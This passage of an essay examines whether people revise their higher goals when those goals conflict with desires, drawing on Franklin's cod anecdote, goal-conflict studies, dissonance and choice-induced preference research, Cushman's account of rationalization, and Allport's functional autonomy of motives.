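The third premise distinguishes such a choice from a tie. If someone can't decide between two identical jars of jam, a penny off one settles it, but an extra £500 a year from one career would not usually make the decision easy for someone torn between law and music.

Raz thought such options can't be compared. Ruth Chang disagrees, and thinks they are "on a par", a fourth way of comparing two things besides better, worse and equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary terrible painter, so a composer and a painter can be compared. She then imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, running from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement can't make two artists impossible to compare when they were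 comparable before, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even though neither is better and they aren't equal. This argument is less persuasive than it looks, because a similar one could show that losing one hair at a time never makes a man bald.

The main objection to the small-improvement argument is that we can't assert its first premise, that neither career is better. Perhaps one is better and the person just can't tell which. Or perhaps "better" is vague, as John Broome has argued, so that it is neither true nor false that law is better than music for her. Chang replies that hard choices don't feel like borderline cases of a vague word. We are happy to settle by stipulation whether a borderline bald man counts as bald, but someone choosing a career would feel that a stipulation had missed the point. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on how a choice feels, and people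 may feel that way just because careers matter more than baldness.

The conflict claim fails in such a case whichever of these philosophers is right. Suppose the person's only goal above both careers is to have a good life. If the careers are incommensurable or on a par, or if it is vague which is better, this goal doesn't determine which she should choose. If one career is better but she can't tell which, the goal favours that career, but this can't settle her choice. She can still decide. Raz thinks that people often choose between options that their reasons leave open, and someone who has spent five years learning the clarinet may have reasons to continue that she didn't have at the start.

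The defender's best option is to deny that such conflicts are common. Most people rarely choose a career, and the question of whether to go for a run or out for dinner may usually have a definite answer.

### Conflict in ordinary life

Robert Emmons and Laura King made one of the first attempts to measure how often people's goals conflict. In *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988), they asked 88 undergraduates to each list 15 personal strivings and rate, for each pair, whether success in one would help or harm the other. Those who reported more conflict also reported more negative feelings, depression and physical complaints, and had visited the health centre more often over the past year. The ratings of conflict were stable when Emmons and King followed students up a year later.

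The most relevant result comes from a third study, in which the researchers sampled students' thoughts and activities at random over three weeks. Students were less likely to act on strivings that conflicted with others, but spent more time thinking about them. They seem to have been stuck. If a higher goal settled these conflicts promptly, we would expect students to act on the striving it favored and stop thinking about the conflict.

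The stable ratings are weaker evidence of this. Running and late dinners could conflict for years even if the runner resolved the conflict sensibly each time. Gorges and Grund also warn that asking people to search a grid for conflicts can draw their attention to ones that never trouble them in practice. Researchers also usually add up the ratings in the grid, so help between goals cancels out harm. A student whose goals help one another by 10 points and harm one another by 10 gets the same score as a student whose goals don't affect one another.

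Much of the later research is about whether conflict between goals makes people unhappy. A 2017 meta-analysis by Joanna Gray, Daniel Ozer and Robert Rosenthal found that people with more goal conflict tended to have more psychological distress and somewhat lower wellbeing. The evidence that conflict causes the distress is weaker, and unhappy people may simply notice more conflicts. In a survey of more than 200 young adults, described in the University of Exeter's *Goal conflict linked to psychological distress*, goal conflict was associated with symptoms of anxiety and depression but did not predict that they would get worse over the next month. Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015), in *Goal conflict and well-being*, also judged the evidence of harm to be weaker for goal conflict than for ambivalence about a single goal.

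The conflict claim depends more on how people settle conflicts than on how they feel about them. One experiment by Freitas and colleagues, described by Gorges and Grund, gives a hint. The researchers led some participants to think of more concrete goals and others to think of more abstract ones, and those with concrete goals reported more conflict. We'd expect this if "be a good friend" and "do well at work" clash only when someone has to decide what to do on a particular day. Thinking about the abstract goal may help people resolve the clash, as a defender of the claim might hope, or it may only help them overlook it.

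The best record of conflicts as they happen is *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012). The researchers gave handheld computers to 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students. The devices went off seven times a day for a week, and people answered 92% of the signals. Each time they answered, they reported any desire they had felt in the last half hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it.

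People reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink. About 47% conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and people tried to resist 42%. They acted on 17% of the desires they tried to resist and 70% of the others. These figures don't show how much resisting a desire reduces the chance of acting on it, since the desires people resisted may have differed from the others in other ways.

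Hofmann and colleagues call the goals that conflict with a desire "higher order", but they usually aren't higher in the sense used here. Someone on a diet who wants pie does not want it for the sake of her diet, so neither goal is above the other. If she resists, she is acting on one of the two conflicting goals, and no third goal has to be involved. If she is dieting for her health, that goal also conflicts with eating the pie.

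The strength of the desire, the behavior of people nearby and alcohol all affected the outcome, and these had little to do with anybody's higher goals. When people tried to resist, they acted on about 11% of their weakest desires and 26% of those they called irresistible. They tried to resist 28% of the time if someone nearby was already doing what they wanted to do, and 38% otherwise. The few who were very drunk acted on 55% of the desires they tried to resist and 66% of those they didn't, so trying made little difference. A defender of the conflict claim can dismiss many of these cases as lapses, but then can't count the successes as evidence for the claim without knowing why people resisted.

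Some people may settle their conflicts in advance, so that a beeper study would not record them. People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported less conflict and also resisted less. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) likewise describes evidence that such people have fewer desires that conflict with their goals, and are not necessarily better at resisting desires in the moment. The runner could move her dinners to Fridays and never have to choose on a Tuesday. If she did this for the sake of a goal above both, the conflict claim would be true of her, though Hofmann and colleagues' method would record no conflict.

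Deciding which goal comes first doesn't necessarily end the conflict. In the experiments described in *Managing conflicting goals through prioritization?* (2021), people worked on two competing goals at once. Those who prioritized one did not feel less conflict, and when the experimenters stressed that both goals mattered, they felt more. The researchers acknowledge that the conflict may have caused the prioritizing. Still, the participants seem to have kept wanting the goal they put second, as we would expect if they valued each goal for its own sake.

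People can also alternate between conflicting goals. If a commuter drives on some days and catches the bus on others, most models of travel attribute the variation to something the researcher hasn't measured. Hawkins and Armantalab describe an alternative by Joffre Swait and Anthony Marley, in which the variation comes from pursuing several goals that the traveller can't achieve together, including variety itself. A person who alternates makes some progress on each goal over a month, even if no higher goal favours either on a given morning. People sometimes alternate for the sake of a higher goal, as when a parent divides evenings between two children. But someone might also go to dinner this week just because she ran last week and now misses her friends.

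### Cutting back one goal for another

So far the losing goal has mostly stayed the same, but conflicts that keep recurring can change what a person wants. Suppose that after a year of tired Wednesdays the runner stops wanting her evenings with friends to run late, and says that she changed because of her running. (People who give in to a desire sometimes change the goal it conflicted with, which is a different case.)

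The runner has cut back one goal for the sake of another that isn't above it, as Miriam did when she gave up seeking promotion for her family. To reconcile this with the revision claim, a defender has to show that both of the runner's goals serve the same higher goal, and that the runner made the change for the sake of that higher goal.

Sometimes this is easy. If the person who wanted to stay in touch with friends gives up big parties to make time to help people like Tom, she has replaced one means of staying in touch with another that works better. She would say so if asked, and she would lose interest in helping people move if it stopped bringing her closer to them.

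However, a shared higher goal doesn't always explain why one of two conflicting goals changes. *The Take Control Course*, an article on a form of group therapy based on Powers's control theory, describes a mother who wants to let her daughter do normal things and also wants to keep her safe. She has two control loops with different reference values for the same variable. If one is set for the girl to go out four nights a week and the other for her to stay in every night, and both act equally strongly, the girl will go out about two nights a week and both errors will remain. The mother presumably wants both things for her daughter's good. That goal might be better served by three nights or one, or it might be too vague to determine a number. If the mother comes to want less freedom for her daughter because her own fear has worn her down, the goal of her daughter's good doesn't explain the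 change.

The runner's only obvious parent goal is a good life. If "a good life" just means whatever she loves for its own sake, the dinners will contribute to it as long as she loves them, so it would be pointless to ask whether she would drop them if they stopped contributing. The defender needs a more definite goal, one that the dinners could fail to serve while she still enjoyed them.

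## Higher aims changed to permit a desire

*The Autobiography of Benjamin Franklin* describes how the smell of frying fish led him to abandon a principle. As a young man, Franklin had resolved not to eat animals. He agreed with Thomas Tryon, an English writer on diet, that catching a fish was a kind of unprovoked murder, because no fish had done people any injury that could justify it. On his first voyage from Boston, his ship lay becalmed off Block Island and the crew began catching cod. Franklin had once loved fish, and these smelled very good as they cooked. He wavered for a while between principle and inclination. Then he remembered seeing smaller fish come out of the cods' stomachs, and thought, "If you eat one another, I don't see why we mayn't eat you."

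He dined heartily. From then on he ate what other people ate, and went back to a vegetable diet only now and then. He remarks that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, because one can "find or make a reason for everything one has a mind to do".

Before the voyage, Franklin refused fish because he aimed not to kill harmless animals. He did not hold that aim for the sake of eating cod, so the cod dinner was not a higher goal. If he changed the aim in order to have the dinner, the revision claim is false of him, unless a goal higher than both explains the change. But he could have eaten the cod without changing his aim. The table gives four versions of the story, which differ in what he would think and do afterwards.

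| What happened | What he thinks of the dinner the next day | What he does when someone next offers him meat or fish |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | He did wrong | Tries to refuse |
| An exception | It was all right, because the ship was becalmed | Refuses |
| A reinterpreted aim | It was never murder, because cod eat other fish | Eats cod, refuses mutton |
| A replaced aim | He no longer minds killing animals for food | Eats either |

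In the first two versions Franklin's aim is unchanged, since he would still count an ordinary fish dinner as a failure. The last two are upward revisions, because he now accepts a dinner he would once have called murder. An exception can also grow into a reinterpretation. If Franklin excused himself on every calm day, and then on every day at sea, he would eventually have a different rule.

His reasoning sounds like the third version. He still seems to think that killing a harmless animal needs a justification, but a cod no longer has to harm *people* to justify killing it. He had already seen the small fish when the crew opened the cod, and they made no difference to him until he was hungry for cod, so he can't explain the change by saying that he had learned a new fact. The fact that cod eat smaller fish also has nothing to do with what leads to what, so discovering it wouldn't excuse the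 change.

His later behavior looks more like the fourth version. Sheep don't eat one another, so his argument gave him no reason to go back to eating whatever other people ate. Either the argument was an excuse and he had already stopped caring much about the animals, or he stopped caring soon afterwards. He wrote the story down many years later, as a joke against himself, so we can't tell from it which happened. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to measure how much people care about the higher aim before and after they make such an argument.

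### When temptation changes a person's judgement

Philosophers have traditionally treated giving in to temptation as the first version in the table, in which someone judges that she should refuse but doesn't. Richard Holton thinks this leaves out much of what happens. May and Holton (2012) distinguish acting against one's best judgement from being too ready to revise a resolution, which is an intention meant to withstand the desires one expects to have. The two often, but not always, occur together. Franklin, for example, abandoned his resolution when he smelled fish frying, but by the time he ate he agreed with what he was doing.

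According to *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007), Holton counts revising an intention as weakness of will only when the person should not have revised it in those circumstances. If the runner resolves to run on Tuesday but cancels because she has sprained her ankle, she isn't weak-willed.

Holton also makes the empirical claim that temptation often works "not simply by overcoming one's better judgement, but by corrupting one's judgement" (quoted in Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions*). Holton calls this judgement shift and thinks it normally happens when people are tempted.

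Holton draws on a 1983 study by the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller as evidence. According to Metapsychology's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, his book on the will, children could immediately have the sweet they liked less or wait for the one they liked more. Children who had rated the two sweets as close in value, and were then strongly tempted to stop waiting, tended to lower their opinion of the sweet they were waiting for.

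This is a small example of what the revision claim rules out. The child's higher goal is to get the better sweet, and waiting is her means. Her wish to stop waiting seems to make her value the higher goal less. If she had only decided that the sweet wasn't worth such a long wait, she would have been judging the means, and she could have liked the sweet as much as before.

The study has two limitations. The shift appeared when the child liked the sweets almost equally to begin with, so a small change was enough to reverse the preference. Thinking less of a sweet for one afternoon is also not comparable to giving up a principle.

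Judgement shift is also a broader category than upward revision. Suppose a woman who has given up smoking for her health wants a cigarette at a party. She might decide that one cigarette won't damage her lungs, which changes a belief about causes but not her aim. She might decide that parties don't count, which is an exception. Or she might decide that she doesn't care very much about being healthy at seventy. Desire has affected her judgement in all three cases, but she has changed her aim only in the third. Holton needs only the general claim, because he is explaining why resolutions help. Anyone who uses his account against the revision claim needs to know how often people's judgement shifts in the third way.

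### Eating meat and caring about animals

People who like meat but disapprove of harming animals are in roughly Franklin's position every day. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) tested whether eating meat changes how much people care about animals. They gave some participants dried beef to eat and others dried nuts. All participants then reported how much moral concern they felt for animals and judged the moral status and mental states of a cow.

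The people who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also reduced, but only indirectly, how much they attributed to the cow the mental states needed for suffering. Since the experimenters decided who ate what, the difference can't be due to meat-lovers already caring less about cows.

Someone who decides that cows can't suffer may still want to avoid causing suffering. She has changed a belief, perhaps for a bad reason, and her aim no longer applies to cows. If she instead decided that she owed animals less concern, she would be changing something closer to the aim itself. Loughnan and colleagues found a more direct effect on concern and moral status than on beliefs about suffering, which fits upward revision better than a change of belief alone would.

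Still, the participants made these judgements after one snack. Eating beef may simply make people think of cows as food, without any conflict to resolve. Rating how much concern one owes to animals is also very different from changing how one lives. A participant who gave the cow a low rating might have refused to hurt one an hour later.

*Don't mind meat?* (2012) reports three further studies of people's beliefs about animal minds. In the first, people ascribed weaker mental capacities to animals they considered suitable to eat. This could be because they eat the animals they already think mindless. In the second, reminding meat eaters of the link between meat and animal suffering led them to deny minds to food animals. In the third, people who expected to eat meat soon denied animals' minds more, and this denial was associated with less unpleasant feeling.

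The third study supports the 2010 result with participants who had not yet eaten anything, so having just eaten beef can't explain their answers. Like Franklin, they seem to have justified the meal to themselves before it began. But the researchers measured beliefs about minds, so the study doesn't show that anyone cared less about suffering.

### Excuses that leave the aim alone

People also prepare for indulgence by deciding that they have earned it, which requires no new view of the world. Psychologists call this self-licensing. For example, a dieter who has just spent an hour on dull work might tell herself that she deserves a biscuit.

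If she would otherwise have gone without the biscuit, the excuse helped cause the indulgence and didn't just justify it afterwards. But she still treats the diet as binding, since otherwise she would need no permission. She has made an exception rather than an upward revision, and the amount of dull work she thinks justifies it (an hour) is a rough measure of how much she still cares about the diet.

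The excuses can nevertheless become more generous over time. If the dieter has to work for an hour to earn a biscuit in January but only has to get out of bed to earn one in June, she still earns her biscuits, but the diet no longer restricts what she eats. She may never have decided to give it up. To detect this change, researchers would have to ask her in January what she counts as a failure and ask again in June, because a single laboratory session can record only one excuse.

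### Changing an attitude to fit an act

*Don't mind meat?* explains its results with Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when they notice that two of their thoughts are inconsistent, and they try to remove the discomfort. If one of the thoughts is about something they have already done, they can't undo it, but they can change their attitude so that the act seems less objectionable.

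In the classic test, Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a very dull task was enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the task more favourably than those paid $20. Festinger argued that $20 is a sufficient reason for a small lie, while a student who lied for $1 had to make sense of it some other way.

Later researchers mostly varied freedom of choice instead of pay. In these experiments, students write an essay in favour of a policy they dislike. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may refuse, and tells the others to begin. Students who agreed to write lack the excuse of having been told to, so they should feel more dissonance and move their opinions further towards the position they defended.

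A 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper shows why people came to doubt this research. Their students wrote about banning alcohol on campus, and choice had a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, but each group had only ten students. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) reports a much larger experiment based on this one. Researchers at 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and nearly all the laboratories used an essay about raising tuition fees.

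As in the 1983 experiment, most of the students had given their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure change directly. Croyle and Cooper also had a third group, which wrote in favour of its own view. Because that might strengthen the view, the new team had its third group, also free to refuse, write about other topics that the university might look into. Here are the groups' average results:

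| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Change in support for the policy (on a 9-point scale) | Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse, wrote in favour | 6.50 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Told to write in favour | 4.44 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Free to refuse, wrote about something else | 6.91 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel much freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. The two groups that wrote in favour of the policy differed by only about 0.02 of a standard deviation in how much their opinions changed. The result was similar when the researchers left out students who hadn't followed the essay instructions, and it didn't vary significantly between laboratories.

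Freely writing in favour of the policy moved students about half a point further than writing about something else did, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Students who wrote about something else also moved about half a point, but that may be mostly noise, because students began at about 1.6 on a scale whose lowest value is 1 and so had more room to rise than to fall. Even after writing in favour, the average student was at 2.6, still firmly against the policy.

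Dissonance could explain the half-point, since writing against their own view made students feel more uncomfortable and conflicted. Self-persuasion could also explain it, because a student who spends five minutes listing good uses for the university's money may think of some she hadn't considered. The students' answers about their feelings give the dissonance account little support. Among those who freely wrote in favour, the students who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy. Perhaps the strongest opponents found the task most unpleasant and also moved least.

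The choice between these explanations matters to the revision claim. The claim allows a student to view higher fees more favorably because she has noticed that they could pay for more teachers, since she is then reconsidering a policy because of its effects. But if she views them more favorably because it is unpleasant to have argued for something she opposes, her attitude has changed to suit something she did.

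Critics of the replication pointed out that students who were told to write still felt moderately free, so they too may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this is possible but reply that the equivalent group felt even freer in nine earlier studies, which researchers still read as support for the theory. Most of the earlier studies they list had fewer than 25 people in each group. They don't claim to have refuted cognitive dissonance, since they tested only one way of producing it.

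Their caution seems right. The evidence no longer supports the specific claim that people change their view more when they freely choose to argue against it than when they are told to. Textbooks have long cited this claim as proof that people change their values to fit their conduct, but it would be a mistake to do so now.

### Liking what one has chosen

A second kind of dissonance experiment has held up better. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate household goods, let them choose between two they had rated about equally, and then asked for new ratings. They now rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower.

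This result stood for half a century before M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that it could occur even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 5 for a radio. Ratings are imprecise, and at first she happens to give both a 6. Offered a choice, she takes the toaster because she likes it more. If her second ratings are accurate, she gives the toaster a 6 and the radio a 5. Her ratings differ only after the choice, but the choice reflected a preference she already had.

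Researchers then designed experiments that avoid the problem. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people chose blindly between holiday destinations, so their existing tastes could not guide the choice, and they still came to prefer what they believed they had chosen. In a comparison condition, a computer made the choice for them. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the problem, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the analysis found no sign that unpublished failures explained it.

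In contrast, *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered online experiment that found no support for the idea that merely choosing something makes a person like it more. Participants made decisions involving risk, with incentives. Risky options may differ from holidays because an option worth only what it is likely to pay has few other qualities for anyone to become fond of.

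On balance, choosing probably does change what people like, at least a little and in some domains. But Thailand is not a higher goal than Greece. In these experiments people choose between two options of equal rank, usually ones they like about equally, and end up liking one of them more. This shows that a want can change without any higher goal calling for it, which makes upward revision more believable. It doesn't show a desire altering a principle that stood in its way. Nor does the essay experiment, since the students had no secret wish to pay higher fees. (The fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour is different again, because he gives up a desire that he cannot satisfy.)

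Franklin's case therefore depends mainly on the studies of meat and temptation. These resemble it most closely, but their findings have been tested much less thoroughly than those of the experiments on choice.

### Whether only the stated aim changes

A defender of the revision claim can accept all these results and say that people have changed only what they report. The psychologist Daryl Bem gave the best-known version of this reply in 1967. He thought that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and work out their attitudes by watching what they do, much as an observer would. A student who has just written in favour of higher fees might infer that she can't be so strongly against them. Her answer on the questionnaire can then change without any change in her underlying desires.

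Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, replies that people in choice experiments rate the chosen item higher and also choose it more often in the future. If so, something that guides their behaviour has changed, as well as their description of themselves. This reply doesn't apply to the meat studies, because those participants only made judgements. A defender of the hierarchical view can reasonably say that eating beef only led them to describe themselves as less concerned about animals.

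Other people's expectations could have the same effect. Someone who has just eaten beef in front of an experimenter may not want to sound like a hypocrite when answering the questions that follow. Cushman reviews theories that rationalization exists largely to persuade others. On some of these theories, people may persuade others best by believing the story themselves, in which case the change they report could become real.

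In another version of the reply, the mistake came earlier. Perhaps Franklin never cared much about fish and only realized this when faced with the cod. According to the University of Geneva's *Franklin, Benjamin (1706-1790)*, his motives for his diet included health, frugality and animal suffering. The cod was caught from the ship and cost him nothing, so if he had avoided meat mainly to save money, eating it would be consistent with his real aim, and concern about murder would not have been his main reason for the diet.

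Franklin's behavior before the voyage counts somewhat against this reply. He had kept to his diet even though, as Askin (2024) quotes him in *The Autobiography of Benjamin Franklin (1818)*, it caused inconvenience and people often chided him for his "singularity". He also hesitated over the cod, which he would have had no reason to do if he had cared only about money. Still, the reply raises a real difficulty, because when someone drops an aim easily, it is often hard to tell whether the desire changed the aim or showed how weak it already was. Only a record of how the person behaved before the temptation can help.

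A defender may also suggest that people who rationalize are pursuing a further goal of feeling consistent. That would supply a higher goal in every case, but the suggestion needs independent evidence.

### Whether rationalizing can be sensible

Cushman's larger argument gives the defender a different kind of help. It suggests that changing one's desires to fit one's behaviour is often a good way of learning. He defines rationalization as inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made an action rational, after the action. People then often adopt what they have invented. His argument runs roughly as follows:

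1. Reasoning is only one influence on behaviour. Instincts, habits and social norms also affect what people do, without going through their beliefs and desires.
2. Natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have shaped these influences, so the behaviour they produce is usually useful.
3. The useful information behind that behaviour is not in a form that reasoning can use.
4. If a person asks what beliefs and desires would have made her act reasonable, and adopts them, she puts some of that information into a usable form.
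5. So rationalization improves later reasoning on average, even though the story it tells about the act is false.

One of his examples is a Fijian taboo against eating certain seafood during pregnancy and nursing. Most of the forbidden species are toxic and especially risky for infants, but most mothers avoid them only because of the norm. A mother who rationalizes her behaviour may conclude that the food is dangerous. She can then reason that she shouldn't feed it to her baby or to someone who is ill, though the taboo doesn't cover either case.

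Most of this concerns beliefs, and Cushman acknowledges that it is harder to see how a person could learn a new desire from her habits. Habit and reasoning start from the same basic rewards, so a man who habitually eats cake learns nothing by concluding that he likes cake. Cushman answers that habits contain information about what is worth doing as a means. A tennis player who always rushes to the net after serving may realize that this helps her win points, and adopt it as a subgoal.

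That answer fits the revision claim well. The player has added a lower goal that serves a higher one, and she wants to win just as much as before. Cushman's account of instinct allows more, since a woman who recoils from snakes may acquire a general desire to avoid them. But she has gained a new desire rather than weakened an aim that stood in the way of the recoil.

Cushman also suggests that rationalization approximates Bayesian inference, in which one weighs how well a desire would explain an act against how plausible that desire was beforehand. Some invented numbers show what this would mean for Franklin. Suppose that before the dinner he is 80% confident that he objects to killing fish. If he has no objection, the chance that he eats the cod is 90%. If he does object but is hungry, suppose the chance is 50%. After the dinner, his confidence that he objects should be

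(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 69%.

But on Cushman's account, people treat the act as if reasoning alone had produced it. A man who objects to killing fish and acts only on reasons would hardly ever eat one. If the chance that he would is 2% instead of 50%, the same calculation gives a probability of about 8% that Franklin objects. By leaving his appetite out of the explanation, Franklin would go from fairly sure that he objects to almost sure that he doesn't.

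The fiction is therefore most misleading in cases of temptation. It could still be useful if appetite were a reliable guide to the matter in question. The smell of frying cod is good evidence that cod is nourishing, which Franklin already knew, but it tells him nothing about whether it is wrong to kill one. Cushman's argument assumes that reasoning and instinct ultimately serve the same purpose, biological fitness. Someone who refuses fish for the sake of the fish has an aim that may have little to do with her own fitness, and her instincts have no particular authority on it. (Feelings can sometimes be wiser than principles, as readers of *Huckleberry Finn* generally think Huck's are when he can't bring himself to turn in a runaway slave.)

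In a commentary on Cushman's article, Thomas and Sarnecka doubt that rationalization helps by making beliefs more accurate. They argue that it sometimes leads to more adaptive decisions by making beliefs less accurate. Believing that cows feel nothing might be an example, if it let someone eat well without distress.

This dispute does little to support the revision claim, whoever is right. Franklin didn't pursue evolutionary fitness as a goal, just as the runner didn't train for the sake of her blood chemistry, so fitness doesn't rank above his principle in the relevant sense. If Cushman is right, he has explained why people might have evolved to change their aims to fit their behaviour, which makes upward revision more plausible.

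### How long the changes last

Most of these experiments ended too soon to show whether people's aims had really changed or would return by the next morning. Vaidis and colleagues asked students for their opinions as soon as the students had finished writing, and Loughnan and colleagues' participants gave their judgements after the snack. People in such experiments may waver only briefly, then go back to caring about animals and opposing higher fees.

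PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes the study with the longest follow-up. People rated holiday destinations, chose between pairs of similar ones, and rated them all again immediately and three years later. After three years, they still rated the destinations they had chosen as more desirable. This happened only when they had made the choice themselves, not when a computer had instructed them, so the passage of time alone can't explain it. Since a choice between two similar holidays can affect preferences for three years, it would be rash to assume that all the other changes are short-lived.

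But a liking for Greece faces little pressure to change, because it forbids nothing and nobody is likely to argue with it. When someone relaxes a principle for one dinner, she feels pressure to return to it from guilt, friends who share it, and her memory of why she adopted it. She may also feel pressure to keep it relaxed. Franklin's companions had found his diet a nuisance, and after the voyage he could eat what they ate at every meal. The smell of the cod explains why he ate fish at one dinner, but this convenience may explain why he so seldom went back to vegetables.

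## Means that become ends, and ends given up

Franklin relaxed his principle because he wanted something it forbade. People also change their higher aims when nothing tempts them. Someone may take up an activity as a means and come to love it more than the end it was for, or she may stop wanting an end after finding that nothing she tries will achieve it.

### Money and virtue

Mill says in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, because it is worth only what it will buy. But people associate it with the things it buys and come to want it for itself. Their desire to have money can be stronger than their desire to spend it, and can keep growing as their desires for the things it would buy fade. Mill thinks the same happens with power, fame and virtue, and that people at first want virtue only because it brings pleasure and protects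 them from pain.

Mill also holds that people desire nothing except happiness. He reconciles this with the miser's desire for money for its own sake by saying that the miser wants it "as part of the end". In his view, music is part of a music lover's happiness rather than a means to it, and money can become part of a person's happiness in the same way.

In the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called this a "naked and glaring contradiction". Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore asked how coins could be part of a feeling. Mill's idea works better if happiness is broader than a feeling. In *Are merit and appreciation instrumental aims?*, Fowers (2026) makes a similar distinction. He responds to a theory that treats love as a means to significance by arguing that love helps to constitute significance. If virtue helps to constitute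 a happy life, a person can want it for its own sake and still want nothing outside happiness.

Even so, Mill's miser has changed his higher end. Suppose that at twenty he thinks of a happy life as one of travel, good food and company, and saves so that he can afford them. At sixty he has a fortune, has never travelled, eats soup alone and thinks his life has gone well. At twenty he would have called this a clear failure, so he has replaced part of his end, as Miriam did when she stopped requiring her career to be useful. He still calls his aim "happiness", but different things now satisfy it.

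When he came to love money, he gained a new final goal, but he could have gone on wanting to travel as much as before. That change alone was therefore not an upward revision. Similarly, a woman who learns to cook in order to save money may come to love cooking and still want to save. A case counts against the revision claim only if the new end leads someone to alter or drop the old one.

### Functional autonomy

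The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adults' motives regularly become independent of the motives they grew out of. He was arguing against Sigmund Freud and William McDougall, who traced all adult motives back to a few instincts. Allport compared a mature motive to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets any nourishment from it. His examples include:

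- A man who went to sea to earn a living is now a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea.
- A musician who first practised because someone had insulted his playing now loves his instrument, though he is far beyond the reach of such insults.
- A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards cost him money.
- A mother looked after an unwanted baby because she feared the neighbours and the law, and perhaps hoped for support in old age. She remains devoted to the child when he has grown up to be a criminal who drains her resources.

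Allport also describes a businessman, long since financially secure, who works himself into ill health and sometimes back into poverty for the sake of his plans. He adds that people often lose "allegiance to their original aims" because they prefer the means of achieving them. They would then be giving up a higher goal for a lower one, but he gives no figures for how often this happens.

One objection is that an old reward may still maintain the habit. The banker may miss the company of a crew, which he enjoyed from the start. The musician may still play to be admired, which serves the same wish to be well thought of that made the insult hurt. In that case the motive isn't independent, and Allport has overlooked what it depends on. The mother's case is harder to explain this way, because her neighbours now criticize her for indulging her son and she can expect no support from him. If she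 now enjoys caring for him, that is a new reward, and her original motives are still gone.

In 1942, David McClelland raised another objection, proposing that functional autonomy was an extinction phenomenon. Extinction is the gradual fading of a habit after its reward stops, so an apparently independent motive may just be a habit that hasn't faded yet. This could explain some of Allport's experimental evidence. In one study, Olson irritated rats' ears by applying collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, twice over four days. A month after the experiment began, no irritation was visible under a microscope, but the rats still cleaned their ears far more than untreated rats did. Allport acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether the habit was permanent. A habit that weakened by 10% a week would still have about two-thirds of its strength after four weeks, but less than 1% after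 a year.

Other items on his list may not involve goals at all. He mentions a mollusc that burrows in time with the tides and keeps the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory with no tide. Mill had already pointed out that "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". For example, a retired man who still gets up at six may not have come to value early rising.

### When an activity and its goal feel like one thing

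In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) propose that people come to experience an activity as its own end when they perceive the activity and its goal as inseparable. They call this means-ends fusion. They expect it to be stronger the more often the activity and goal have occurred together, the fewer other things each is linked to, the more similar the two are, and the sooner the goal is reached after the activity. Fishbach and Woolley point out in *The structure of intrinsic motivation* that someone taking a stroll in the park may find it strange to be asked why. She would have an answer if she were walking through the same park to get to work.

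Woolley and Fishbach tested the effect of a reward's timing in *It's about time* (2018). In one experiment, paid participants read an excerpt from a book, some expecting a bonus immediately and others in a month. Those who expected it immediately enjoyed the reading more and were more likely to choose to keep reading when they had free time. In another experiment, intrinsic motivation was also higher with an immediate bonus than with no bonus, so the difference wasn't only due to annoyance at waiting.

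This is some evidence that a means can gain value of its own within a few minutes. But the pleasure of being paid may have put people in a better mood for reading. The experiment also gives no evidence that anyone's higher goal changed, since people who enjoyed the book presumably wanted the money just as much. Fusion differs somewhat from what Allport described. His banker no longer needs a sailor's wages, whereas a fused activity feels good because the person still wants the goal and feels she is already reaching it.

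Rewards can also have the opposite effect. In a 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett, children who already liked drawing drew to win a "Good Player Award". Later, when they could no longer win an award, they drew much less. Fishbach and Woolley attribute this to the award weakening the link between drawing and self-expression. Drawing, which the children had done for its own sake, had become partly a means of winning an award.

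### Taking the original end away

Lepper and his colleagues used the free-choice test, in which they remove the original end and see whether the person continues the activity. The result is easy to misread unless the test meets several conditions.

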